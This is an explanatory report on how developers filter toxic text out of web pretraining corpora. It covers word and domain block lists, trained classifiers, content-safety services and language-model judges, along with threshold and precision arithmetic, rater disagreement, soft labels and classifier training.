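# Toxicity classifiers and content-safety tools for filtering web training data

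## Why web text is filtered for toxicity, and the tools available

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers first train it on a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text taken mostly from web pages. Some of these pages contain insults, slurs, threats or pornography, so many developers try to find such text before training and delete, mark or rewrite it. Rude, hateful, threatening or obscene language is usually called toxic, but each tool has its own definition of toxicity, and two tools can classify the same page differently.

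### From web crawl to pretraining corpus

Some companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, crawl the web themselves. Many other developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive that has saved copies of web pages since 2007. Its August 2026 crawl holds 2.14 billion pages, or 360 TiB of uncompressed content, according to *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026). Most of the text in such a crawl is useless for training as it stands because it consists of menus, error messages, gibberish and duplicate pages.

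C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is an early attempt to clean web text with simple rules, described in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). Its builders took the April 2019 crawl, kept only lines that end in a punctuation mark, dropped pages with fewer than five sentences or with a curly bracket (a sign of program code), removed repeated passages and kept only English. They also dropped every page that contained any word on a public list of "bad words". In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) built the corpus with and without that last rule. The rule cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million (8%) and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion (21%). The removed pages were on average about three times as long as the ones that stayed, as one would expect, since a longer page is more likely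 to contain a listed word.

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024, *The FineWeb Datasets*) built FineWeb, a newer and far larger corpus, from 96 crawls. They extracted the main text from each page's raw HTML, dropped addresses on a block list of adult sites, kept pages that a language detector scored as English, and applied rules against repetitive or malformed text. This left about 36 trillion tokens, which fell to 20 trillion after they removed near-duplicates within each crawl and to 15 trillion after they applied further rules, some of them C4's. Nearly all of these steps target junk and repetition, and none uses a toxicity classifier, so anyone who wants one has to add it. *Apertus* (2025) describes how the developers of that multilingual model did this, scoring FineWeb and its multilingual companion FineWeb-2 in nine languages and dropping the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity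 scores in each language.

### How a model picks up abusive language

Pretraining adjusts a model to predict the text that follows in its corpus, without distinguishing decent continuations from vile ones. If insults often follow a certain kind of opening in the corpus, the model becomes likely to produce insults after that kind of opening.

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, tested how training text affects a model's toxicity. They further trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on about 150,000 web documents, using non-toxic text for one version and toxic text for another. Each version then wrote 25 short passages without a prompt, and the researchers scored them with Perspective API, Google's toxicity-scoring service. The chance that at least one of the 25 passages was toxic was 33% for the original GPT-2, 9% after extra training on non-toxic text, and 93%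 after extra training on toxic text. Even when given harmless opening words, the cleaner version still had a 23% chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts, compared with 48% for the original. Because GPT-2 had already learned from toxic pages before the experiment, the result is only indirect evidence about a model that has never been trained on them.

### Four kinds of tool

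The tool that needs the least computation is a block list, a list of words or web addresses used to mark matching documents for removal. It only requires comparing strings, and a list of addresses can be applied before a page's text is extracted. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) used UT1, a collection of lists that schools use to control internet access; its adult section has about 3.7 million records. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) combined a list of 4.6 million domains with a score for suspicious words in the address, and found that common block lists wrongly include popular blogging platforms. Word lists are even less precise because they ignore context. When Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 pages that C4's word list had removed into groups by topic, only 31% of the pages fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups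 concerned science, medicine, law and politics. Much of that is topical text, which discusses a harm without promoting it. Word lists also miss hateful writing that avoids the listed words.

A toxicity classifier is a program trained on labelled examples to score a text's toxicity, usually between 0 and 1. In the *Apertus* design, an existing language model converts each document into a row of numbers, and a small neural network, one per language, converts those numbers into a score. Because its input is running text, the classifier can in principle distinguish a slur in a court report from the same slur in a threat, but only to the extent that its labelled examples taught it the difference. The developer pays once for the labels and then for computing time. Penedo and colleagues ran a similarly built classifier, which scored educational value, over all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb in 6,000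 hours of H100 time. This would cost $18,000 at an assumed rent of $3 an hour.

Developers can use a content-safety service instead of training their own classifier. They send text to a company's server and receive scores. Perspective API, which Google has since decided to close, was free. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety returns separate ratings for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Microsoft bills by the "text record" of up to 1,000 characters, with 5,000 records a month free. The current rate is $0.38 per 1,000 records, according to Turbo360, which sells software for managing Azure costs. Each request can hold up to 10,000 characters, according to a guide from Defra, the British environment ministry, so longer pages must be split. These prices suit a website checking its comments, but filtering a training corpus would cost far more. C4 holds about 750 GB of text, or at least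 750 million records at one byte per character, which would cost about $285,000. FineWeb would cost about $23 million, assuming roughly four characters per token, which is over a thousand times the estimate for the home-run classifier.

The newest approach is to ask a large language model to judge each page according to written instructions. The instructions can spell out distinctions that a word list cannot express, such as the difference between a history of a massacre, which is acceptable, and a call for one. Developers can also change them without collecting new labels. This approach takes a lot of computing time, because the model may have billions of parameters and has to process every page. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes scoring the safety of pretraining text with a 7-billion-parameter model, alongside a lighter classifier trained on 10,000 annotated examples. Developers often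 compromise by having the large model label a sample of pages and training a small classifier on those labels. Penedo and colleagues did this for educational value, using 460,000 pages labelled by the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) applied the idea to toxicity too, with separate prompts for educational content, science and engineering, and toxic content.

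These tools mostly flag different text, so a developer's choice of tool affects what gets removed. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran two word lists, two classifiers and three "guardrail" models (language models trained to judge whether a message is safe) on about 308,000 sentences from Common Crawl. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Two of the guardrails had a kappa of 0.60 with each other, but the third, Meta's Llama Guard, had only 0.30 and 0.34 with them. Of the four older filters, a plain list of sexual words agreed best with the guardrails, at 0.25 to 0.50, and the other three agreed with them only weakly. The exact figures may not carry over to whole corpora, because guardrails normally judge chat messages and every sentence in the comparison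 came from a page that mentioned people or groups.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

To filter text by its toxicity score, the developer has to choose a threshold, the score above which a text is flagged. Perspective's documentation recommends anything from 0.3 to 0.9 depending on the purpose (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*), which leaves most of the decision to the developer. Any threshold produces both false positives, which are harmless texts that the filter flags, and false negatives, which are toxic texts that it misses.

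Suppose 40 of 1,000 documents are toxic, a base rate of 4%. This is realistic, since Gehman and colleagues measured 2.1% and 4.3% in two web corpora. Suppose also that the filter catches 80% of the toxic documents and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly toxic | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Harmless | 48 | 912 | 960 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

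Recall is the share of toxic documents that the filter flags, here 32 of 40, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are toxic, here 32 of 80, or 40%. More than half of what this filter removes is harmless, although it wrongly flags only one harmless document in twenty. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall and ranges from 0 to 1. Here it is 2 × 0.40 × 0.80 / (0.40 + 0.80) = 0.53. Accuracy would be a poor guide because the filter is right about 944 documents in 1,000, while a program that never flagged anything would be right about 960.

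The low precision comes from the base rate. On a test set of 1,000 documents, half of them toxic, the same filter would flag 400 toxic documents and 25 harmless ones, for a precision of 94% and an F1 of 0.86. Test sets often contain far more toxic text than the web does, so a published F1 can greatly overstate how well a filter will work on a crawl. F1 also depends on who labeled the test set. The educational classifier of Penedo and colleagues reached an F1 of 82% against labels from Llama 3, so the figure measures how well the small model reproduces Llama 3's labels, not how accurate those labels are.

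Raising the threshold usually increases precision and lowers recall. Removing a fixed share of documents, as the Apertus developers did, avoids choosing a score, but precision still depends on how common toxic documents are. If only 2% of the documents in a language are toxic, a filter that removes the highest-scoring 5% will remove at least three harmless documents for every two toxic ones, however good the classifier is.

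### Toxicity, quality and dangerous knowledge

Developers also use classifiers for two other jobs that are easy to confuse with toxicity filtering. One is quality filtering, which identifies text worth keeping. The quality filter that Longpre and colleagues tested, which Google had used for PaLM, compares each document with Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites, and the developer discards the documents that resemble them least. A toxicity filter instead identifies text to remove and keeps the rest. Quality filtering is much more common. In a table of 17 well-known models from BERT to LLaMA, Longpre and colleagues list a quality filter for all 17 and a toxicity filter for four.

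A quality filter does not reliably remove toxic text. Longpre and colleagues found that highly toxic documents had higher quality scores than documents with little toxicity. Books are a likely reason, since they were the most toxic kind of text in the Pile, a mixed corpus of 22 sources, and also among the best written. A quality filter will pass a well-written novel full of abuse. Builders who want to filter for both quality and toxicity therefore use separate filters, as in *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), whose pipeline has a quality classifier for web text and a separate toxicity step.

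The third job is to remove dangerous technical knowledge, such as instructions for making weapons. Such text can be polite, so a tool that looks for rude or obscene language may not flag it. In the audit by Stranisci and colleagues, Llama Guard flagged as unsafe some sentences that all four older filters had passed. It put 35% of these under intellectual property, 34% under privacy and 7% under indiscriminate weapons, none of which the older filters target. Removing knowledge has its own methods; *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), for example, filters single tokens instead of whole pages. Developers do not always make clear in their reports which of these jobs they did. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) often found this vagueness in the 55 reports they surveyed for *What Are They Filtering Out?*. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) mentions filtering "not safe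 for work" content and personal data before pretraining, and leaves tailored detection of individual harms to future work.

### Borrowed tools, and the order of the work

Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched Perspective in 2017 to help people moderate reader comments, and news sites and forums such as the *New York Times* and Reddit used it to pick out comments for review. In 2020 Gehman and colleagues used it to score the output of language models and the corpora they were trained on. Developers later used it to score training data, as Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering at Jigsaw, recounts in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*. She also warned that it is "easy to overdo it", because a filter that removes too much can remove discussion of often-harassed groups along with the harassment. *Introducing Azure AI Content Safety* (Zarfati, 2023) likewise presented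 that tool as a way to moderate content from users and from AI, at $0.75 per 1,000 text records, about twice today's rate. C4's word list was originally used to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. Web pages are longer and far more varied than comments, and many of the errors in filtered corpora come from that mismatch.

Someone building a filter first decides what counts as toxic and has people or a language model label examples. They then train a classifier on those labels or choose a service. Long documents need a scoring rule, which usually means splitting them into chunks and combining the chunk scores. The builder then sets a threshold and decides whether to delete, mark or rewrite text that scores above it. Finally, they check the filter on text from the actual corpus and report what it removed. Running the cheapest tools first saves money because the expensive ones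 then process only the text that is left. *From Data to Device* (2026), on a German model for mobile phones, describes filters arranged so that the early steps discard as much as possible, in a pipeline that reduced 4.83 trillion words to 0.94 trillion.

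## Defining toxicity and labelling examples

A toxicity classifier reproduces the judgements in its training labels, so its builder has to decide before training what counts as toxic and who will label texts using that definition.

### Jigsaw's definition

Definitions of toxicity usually start from one that Jigsaw, Perspective's developer, wrote for online comments. To count as toxic, a comment must be "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and also be likely to drive people out of the conversation.

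Jigsaw's raters worked from looser instructions than the published definition. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) survey 241 papers that use or study the service, and they point out that raters could mark a comment as toxic either for being rude or for being likely to make people leave. A rater could therefore have marked a crude joke between friends that would drive nobody away, or a polite lecture so tedious that everyone leaves, though neither is toxic under the published definition. Since Perspective learned from the raters' labels, it probably scores more text as toxic than the definition suggests.

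The definition's claim about people leaving is also doubtful. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there and the number of advertisements they saw. Two observational studies from 2021 are consistent with this result. Rathje and colleagues found that hostility towards an opposing group was the strongest predictor of shares and retweets on Facebook and Twitter, and Saveski and colleagues found that toxic Twitter conversations tended to have larger reply trees. The experiment is better evidence, because long threads might attract abuse rather than result from it. Abuse may still drive some people away, especially its targets, while holding the attention of others. In that case the effect depends on the reader, and a rater who sees only the text has to guess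 which reader to imagine.

Jigsaw's condition about leaving a discussion barely makes sense for most web pages, because a novel, a product page or a court judgment has no discussion to leave. Developers who filter a corpus with a tool trained on Jigsaw's labels are mostly applying a rule about conversation to other kinds of text.

Perspective also returns separate scores for threats, insults, profanity, identity attacks and severe toxicity. Jigsaw defines each in one sentence and does not explain how they relate to the overall score. Researchers have used the overall score to measure quite different things, sometimes with poor results. When Gervais and colleagues compared Perspective's scores with human judgements of political incivility in congressional tweets, no threshold gave an F1 above 0.33, according to Hartmann and colleagues. The score is also a poor match for hate speech, which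 targets people for characteristics such as race or religion and can be polite, while much rude language is unrelated to anyone's group.

### What raters understand by "toxic"

The word on the rating form affects what raters look for. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) tested this before a large survey. They asked people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, what they look for when deciding whether a comment is "toxic", "offensive" or "hateful". Each person saw only one of the three words, and 225 gave usable answers. Insults came up most often for every word. About 10% of the people asked about "toxic" also mentioned comments that were off-topic or unconstructive, compared with 3% for "offensive" and nobody for "hateful". Threats came up slightly more often for "toxic", at 16% against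 11% for each of the other words. With fewer than 80 people per word, differences of a few percentage points could easily be chance, but "toxic" drew the widest range of answers, and the researchers chose it for that reason. Someone who wants to remove only hate speech from a corpus should probably ask raters about something narrower than toxicity.

Written rules can leave annotators less to judge, though whoever writes the rules then makes some of those judgements. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) describes a set of Reddit comments labelled for personal attacks. The annotators counted vulgar insults, ridicule, condescension and accusations of stupidity or ignorance as personal attacks. They labelled a merely rude reply an attack only if its writer had not engaged with the comment above. Applying that rule requires the surrounding thread,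 which is not available to a classifier that scores a single comment.

### Wikipedia comments and Civil Comments

Much of the field's labelled data comes from a few collections of comments that Jigsaw helped to create or release. The earliest comes from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, had crowd-workers label more than 100,000 comments for personal attacks, then trained a classifier on those labels and used it to score another 63 million comments. They judged the classifier by how many crowd-workers it could replace, and found that its scores were as good as the pooled judgement of three. This is a sensible test when people disagree, because it doesn't treat any one person's answer as the truth. However, personal attacks are a narrower category than toxicity, and an obscene remark aimed at nobody would not normally count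 as one.

Jigsaw's 2017 public competition on Kaggle, a machine-learning contest website, used Wikipedia comments with six yes-or-no labels: toxic, severely toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate. Its 2019 competition used a larger collection, Civil Comments, of about 2 million comments posted on independent English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017. Up to ten people rated most of these comments, and more than ten rated some of them, according to *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023). The dataset records the fraction of raters who called each comment toxic. For 448,000 comments, it also records whether raters saw a reference to an identity such as race or ethnicity. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) introduced identity labels of this kind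 so that researchers could test whether a classifier scores comments differently when they mention particular groups.

These collections let researchers train and compare classifiers cheaply, but they consist of short English comments, mostly written in reply to someone, and the Civil Comments are about ten years old. Many test sets are also based on the rating scheme that produced Perspective's training data. Hartmann and colleagues argue that a high score on such a test shows that a classifier follows Jigsaw's scheme, but not whether the scheme measures toxicity well.

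### From several ratings to one label

Most classifiers need a single label per text, so when several people rate the same text, the builder has to combine their ratings. Kumar and colleagues collected five ratings for each of 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and the largely anonymous forum 4chan. They asked raters, "How toxic do you personally find this comment?", and offered five answers from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic".

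One of the comments called another user "a weirdo making memes online all day". Two raters found it very toxic, one moderately toxic, one slightly toxic and one not toxic at all. The maximum rating is therefore "very toxic", and the median, or middle, rating is "moderately toxic". By majority vote, the comment is labelled toxic if the threshold is "moderately toxic", but not if it is "very toxic". Kumar and colleagues used the median because a single unusual rater often determined the maximum.

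A yes-or-no label discards information about how many raters called a comment toxic. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis* turned the Civil Comments fractions into majority labels, a common choice that gives a comment four raters in ten called toxic the same label as one that none did. A builder can instead keep the fraction as a soft label and train the classifier to predict it.

Using more raters makes the result more stable but costs more. In a pilot where ten raters labelled each of 200 comments, Kumar and colleagues measured how many ratings it took for the share of raters calling a comment toxic to come within 10% of its final value. Two ratings were enough for 37% of the comments and five for 78%, after which each extra rater added little. They paid $1 for a session of 20 comments, so five ratings cost 25 cents per comment. At that rate, labelling 100,000 comments would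 cost $25,000 before fees.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of texts on which raters gave the same answer, but it overstates agreement when toxic text is rare. In a small check described in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, two annotators agreed on 96 of 100 comments, but their Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance agreement, was only 0.69. Together, these figures imply that both annotators flagged five comments as attacks, both passed 91, and they split on four, so they agreed on five of the nine comments that at least one of them considered an attack.

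Cohen's kappa compares two raters who have both judged every text. Crowdsourced data rarely looks like that, since different people rate different comments and some comments get more ratings than others. Krippendorff's alpha handles both complications:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is how often two ratings of the same text differ. Expected disagreement is how often two ratings differ when drawn at random from the ratings of all texts. Alpha is 1 when raters always agree, about 0 when they agree as often as chance would predict, and below 0 when they agree less often than that.

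If each annotator in the example flagged seven comments, there are 14 "attack" ratings and 186 others. Two ratings drawn at random from these 200 differ with a probability of 2 × 14 × 186 ÷ (200 × 199), or 0.131. The annotators actually differed on 4% of comments, so alpha is 1 − 0.04 ÷ 0.131 = 0.69, almost the same as kappa. On a scale with several steps, alpha can also treat a disagreement between "not at all" and "extremely" as worse than one between neighbouring answers.

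Alpha gives one number for a whole dataset, so it cannot identify which comments raters disagreed about. To find them, Kumar and colleagues measured the spread of each comment's five ratings. All five raters chose the same answer for only 15% of comments. Even when the median rating was "not at all toxic", the raters were unanimous only 28% of the time. These figures overstate disagreement on ordinary text, because the researchers picked many comments that a pilot had shown to be contentious.

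Raters agreed even less about why a comment was toxic. They could tick one or more of five reasons, which were insult, profanity, threat, identity attack and sexual harassment. All five raters ticked identical reasons for just 0.4% of the comments they all considered toxic to some degree. The typical group of five had a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.10 on these categories, and the best group reached 0.57. A builder who plans to remove threats but keep profanity would therefore be relying on labels that are likely to be noisier than the overall toxicity label.

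### How much the label depends on the rater

The same survey compared its raters' judgements with Perspective's scores, counting a comment as toxic if its median rating was at least "moderately toxic". Only about half of the comments that Perspective had scored 0.9 or higher were toxic by this measure, although the researchers read such scores as meaning at least a 90% chance of toxicity. (The paper gives 45%, 50% and 51% in different places.) For scores between 0.8 and 0.9, the figure was 37%. Much of the gap came from swearing that the raters didn't consider toxic. For example, Perspective gave "holy shit, you are perfect!" a score of 0.83, but all five raters found it harmless.

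The preference for contentious comments matters less here because the comparison covers only a narrow band of scores. The cut-off matters more, because the raters would have agreed with Perspective more often if "slightly toxic" had counted as toxic. They also saw each comment without its thread, and all of them lived in the United States.

Toxicity ratings also depend on who the raters are. The researchers used a regression to predict whether a person would rate a random comment as toxic, estimating the effect of each trait while holding the others constant. The results are changes in odds, the chance of a "toxic" rating divided by the chance of any other.

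| Trait or experience | Compared with | Odds of a "toxic" rating multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Religion very important | Religion not important | 1.84 |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 |
| Has been a target of toxic comments | Has not | 1.48 |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.24 |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Non-minority | 1.13 |
| Has seen toxic comments online | Has not | 0.78 |

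If a rater who is not LGBTQ+ has a 20% chance of calling a comment toxic (odds of 0.25), an otherwise similar LGBTQ+ rater would have a 29% chance (odds of 0.41). The difference is large enough to change many labels, but far too small to predict how any one person will rate a comment. The researchers found no significant difference between men and women. The two results about past experience are slightly less reliable, because people answered those questions after the rating task, and what they had just read may have influenced their answers.

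Majority labels mostly hide such differences. In this survey, 16% of raters identified as LGBTQ+. Five raters drawn at random from such a pool would have an LGBTQ+ majority about 3% of the time, so the others could nearly always outvote LGBTQ+ raters, even on insults aimed at LGBTQ+ people. Recruiting raters from the groups that a text concerns would help, although people within a group also disagree a good deal. When Kumar and colleagues chose a separate Perspective threshold for each person to predict which comments that person would want to see, average accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.68. Separate thresholds for demographic groups improved accuracy by 21% at most, and for some groupings not at all. A website can offer each reader a personal setting, but a pretraining corpus has to be filtered with one threshold for all of the model's future users.

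People can consider a comment toxic without wanting it deleted. When they rated a comment at least "slightly toxic", they said they would never want to see it only 37% of the time.

### Labels from a language model

Builders of pretraining corpora increasingly have a large language model rate a sample of web pages, then train a small classifier on those ratings. The model, called a judge, follows a rubric, a set of instructions describing each score on a numbered scale. This produces labels for real web pages in the right language, which the Jigsaw collections lack. At the survey's rate of 25 cents per label, human labels for 700,000 pages would cost $175,000, and probably more because a page takes much longer to read than a comment.

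Three recent corpora show how much toxicity labels depend on the rubric. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge for ClassiCC-PT, a Portuguese corpus. Corrêa, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Tucano 2 Cool*, used the open model Qwen2.5-32B for GigaVerbo-v2, also a Portuguese corpus. Fatimah, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *Raising Bars, Not Parameters*, used the same model for GigaLekh, a Hindi corpus.

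| | ClassiCC-PT | GigaVerbo-v2 | GigaLekh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Portuguese | Portuguese | Hindi |
| Judge | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Pages scored by the judge | 200,000 | 700,000 | 320,000 |
| Scale | 0 to 5 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 |
| Scores treated as toxic in the classifier test | 3 and above | 3 and above | 4 and above |
| Classifier's F1 in that test | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

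The ClassiCC-PT rubric covers "offensive content", which includes pornography, hate speech and extremist rhetoric. Pages are meant to accumulate points, with one for mild hints such as improper language, another for dark humour or controversial discussion, a third for stereotypes or tasteless jokes, a fourth for being predominantly offensive but not explicit, and a fifth for explicit pornography, hate speech or extremism. A pornographic page cannot earn both the fourth and fifth points, so GPT-4o must have chosen a level rather than added up points whenever it gave such a page a 5. Because the rubric combines different types of content in one score, a developer cannot use that score to remove hate speech and keep erotic fiction. The point for "controversial discussion" also means that a sober article about abortion could score higher than a recipe, although one point alone would not get it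 removed at a threshold of 3.

The GigaVerbo-v2 rubric is clearer. A score of 1 means that a text is suitable for all audiences, 2 means slight rudeness, and 3 means some insults or offensive language. A 4 covers hate speech, direct threats, severe insults or harmful stereotypes, and a 5 is for the worst material, such as calls for violence. The rubric does not mention pornography, so a sexually explicit page that would get a 5 under the ClassiCC-PT rubric might score much lower here. Like the ClassiCC-PT rubric, it has no exception for text that quotes or reports abuse, so a court report that contains a direct threat fits the description of a 4 unless the judge makes an exception unprompted. Some newer rubrics deal with this by adding a separate class for topical text.

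GPT-4o gave 94% of its sample a score of 0, and only about 3% a score of 3 or more. Corrêa and colleagues set aside the 2.9 million GigaVerbo-v2 documents (0.8% of the corpus) that their classifier scored above 3. Fatimah and colleagues set aside 0.6% of GigaLekh by the same rule, while the Apertus developers dropped 5% of documents in each language. The F1 of 0.70 published for GigaVerbo-v2 comes from a test that treated a score of 3 as toxic, but the corpus keeps pages with that score, so the figure describes a stricter filter than the one the team used.

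### What the labels inherit from the judge

Like the F1 of FineWeb's educational classifier, all three F1 figures measure only agreement with the judge. If GPT-4o wrongly gives high scores to Brazilian slang, a classifier scores better by copying the mistake than by avoiding it. Finding such errors requires comparing the scores with human labels on the same kind of pages.

A rubric leaves much to the model that applies it. GPT-4o had to determine what is "clearly offensive to many" Portuguese speakers, and Qwen2.5 had to separate moderate from high toxicity. Their labels depend on the text they were trained on and on how their developers trained them to treat sensitive subjects, which a corpus builder can neither inspect nor change. In preliminary tests of broader rubrics, the ClassiCC-PT team found a related problem: asking about a page's overall "quality" could produce inconsistent scores,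 because the idea is vague without further detail. The terms "offensive" and "inappropriate" are nearly as vague.

A single score per page also hides disagreement. If five human raters split three to two over a page, the builder would know that it was a hard case. When a model judge returns only a 3, the builder can't tell whether another reader might have chosen 1 or 5. Asking the judge several times would show how stable its answers are, but not how much people with different experiences would disagree.

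Using one judge for several languages can also spread the same errors across corpora. The Hindi team kept the Portuguese team's judge, Qwen2.5, and nearly the same scale, but wrote its rubric in English instead of Portuguese. The best Hindi classifier matched the judge's exact score on 70% of test pages, compared with 89% for the best Portuguese one. The gap could come from less consistent labels from the judge, a weaker classifier or a test set with fewer plainly harmless pages. Both teams chose Qwen2.5 for its general multilingual ability and because its licence let them publish the labels, so other builders can check the labels against their own definition before training on them.

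## Training a classifier on the labels

A classifier uses thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn a text into a toxicity score. Training changes the weights little by little until the scores for the labelled examples are close to their labels. The procedure is nearly the same for a small classifier that runs on a laptop and for one that needs graphics processors (GPUs).

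### The training loop

Before training, the builder splits the labelled texts into three sets. The builder uses the training set to adjust the classifier's weights, and the development set to compare settings, choose a threshold and decide when to stop training. The test set is kept for a final check, so it must not influence any of those steps. *Deep Learning for User Comment Moderation* (2017) describes such a split of Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks, with 69,526 for training, 23,160 for development and 23,178 for testing. The builder should remove near-duplicate web pages before the split, because a copy of a training page in the test set makes the classifier look better than it is.

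Next, a program cuts each text into words or tokens and looks up a vector, or row of numbers, for each one. The classifier combines these vectors into one raw number, z, and converts it to a score q between 0 and 1:

q = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

A z of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a z of 2 gives 0.88 and a z of −2 gives 0.12. The weights start out random, or come from a model trained for something else, so the first scores are usually poor. A formula called the loss measures how poor. The usual choice is cross-entropy, where p is the label and ln is the natural logarithm:

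loss = −[p × ln q + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)]

With a yes-or-no label, p is 1 or 0, so one of the two terms is zero. Confident mistakes produce a large loss. A toxic comment has a loss of 0.11 when scored at 0.9 and 2.30 when scored at 0.1.

A soft label keeps both terms of the loss. If 7 of 10 raters called a comment toxic, p is 0.7. A prediction of 0.7 gives a loss of 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61, and a prediction of 0.9 gives 0.07 + 0.69 = 0.76. No prediction can get below 0.61 for this comment, because that much of the loss comes from the raters' disagreement. The extra 0.15 at a prediction of 0.9 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the prediction is from the raters' votes.

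The computer then calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For the raw number z, the slope of the loss is q − p, the prediction minus the label. With a prediction of 0.9 and a soft label of 0.7, the slope is 0.2, so training lowers the score. A majority vote would have turned the same label into 1, making the slope −0.1, so training would have raised the score.

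The computer repeats this for small batches of examples. One pass through the training set is called an epoch. After too many epochs, a classifier starts to overfit. It fits peculiarities of the training examples that don't hold elsewhere, and its loss on the development set rises. *Apertus* trained its classifier for six epochs and kept the version with the best accuracy on held-out text.

Toxic text is so rare that a random sample of pages may contain few examples, so many builders add toxic examples or drop harmless ones. The training set for Celadon, a classifier described in *Common Corpus* (2025), has equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic samples. Balancing changes what a score means. Suppose a classifier is well calibrated on a balanced set, so that 90% of the texts it scores at 0.9 are toxic. In a corpus where 4% of texts are toxic, only about 27% of the texts with that score would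 be toxic. A builder who balances the training set should therefore choose the threshold on text with a realistic share of toxic pages.

### Does keeping the raters' disagreement help?

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained a toxicity classifier on Civil Comments with soft labels and cross-entropy, as Wulczyn and colleagues had done for personal attacks. It was 96.8% accurate on held-out comments. A program that flags nothing would be about 92% accurate, based on Yue and Vance (2026), who counted 7.6% of 1.25 million comments from the same collection as toxic by majority vote in *"You" Is Not Toxic*.

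A better test is to train the same classifier twice, once on soft labels and once on majority votes. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) did this in *Distributions In, Distributions Out* for politeness ratings, judgements about whether one sentence implies another, and ambiguous photographs. Soft labels raised accuracy on the sentence pairs from 51.8% to 55.3% but made no significant difference to accuracy on the other two tasks. They also brought predictions closer to the raters' votes on all three, lowering the KL divergence by 16% for politeness, 13% for sentence pairs and 32% for photographs. The paper gives 32% as the average, but its table supports that figure only for the photographs. Politeness is the closest of these tasks to toxicity, and there soft labels made the scores reflect disagreement better but did not significantly improve accuracy. Singh and colleagues recommend soft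 labels for toxicity but did not test them on it.

That benefit could still be useful for a filter. A classifier trained on majority votes tends to score disputed pages closer to 0 or 1, whereas one trained on soft labels can give them intermediate scores, which lets the builder decide whether to keep or remove them by adjusting the threshold.

A soft label is a crude estimate when there are few raters. Two thirds of the comments that Yue and Vance studied have four raters, so their labels can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and one careless rater moves a label by 0.25. Plain vote shares also treat every rater as equally reliable. *Soft-Label Integration for Robust Toxicity Classification* (2024) uses a second model to estimate how much weight to give the annotations, which requires some examples with trusted labels. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) tests a shared model with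 a separate output for each rater. This method needs many labels from each person, and 106 raters met the paper's requirement of 50 training posts.

### fastText

FastText, which Joulin, Grave and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification*, needs the least compute of the trained classifiers in common use. It looks up a vector for each word, averages the vectors, and multiplies the average by a set of weights to get the score. Training adjusts both the word vectors and those weights.

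Averaging discards word order, so "You are not an idiot, he is" and "He is not an idiot, you are", which contain the same words, have the same average. FastText recovers some of the order by also giving vectors to short runs of words, called n-grams, such as "are not". On eight sets of reviews, news and similar texts, adding two-word runs raised accuracy by about 1 to 4 points. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) notes that the software can also use pieces of words, which helps with unfamiliar vocabulary. For example, a misspelled insult shares most of its pieces with the correct spelling.

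fastText is crude but extremely fast. Joulin and colleagues trained it on a large set of Amazon reviews in 10 seconds per epoch on ordinary processors, while a 29-layer neural network needed 7 hours on a GPU. fastText told good reviews from bad ones with 94.6% accuracy, compared with 95.7% for the network. Toxicity is probably harder to classify, since a review that contains "terrible" is usually negative but a page that contains a slur may be quoting it. The researchers also doubted that sentiment was the right test for comparing simple and deep models.

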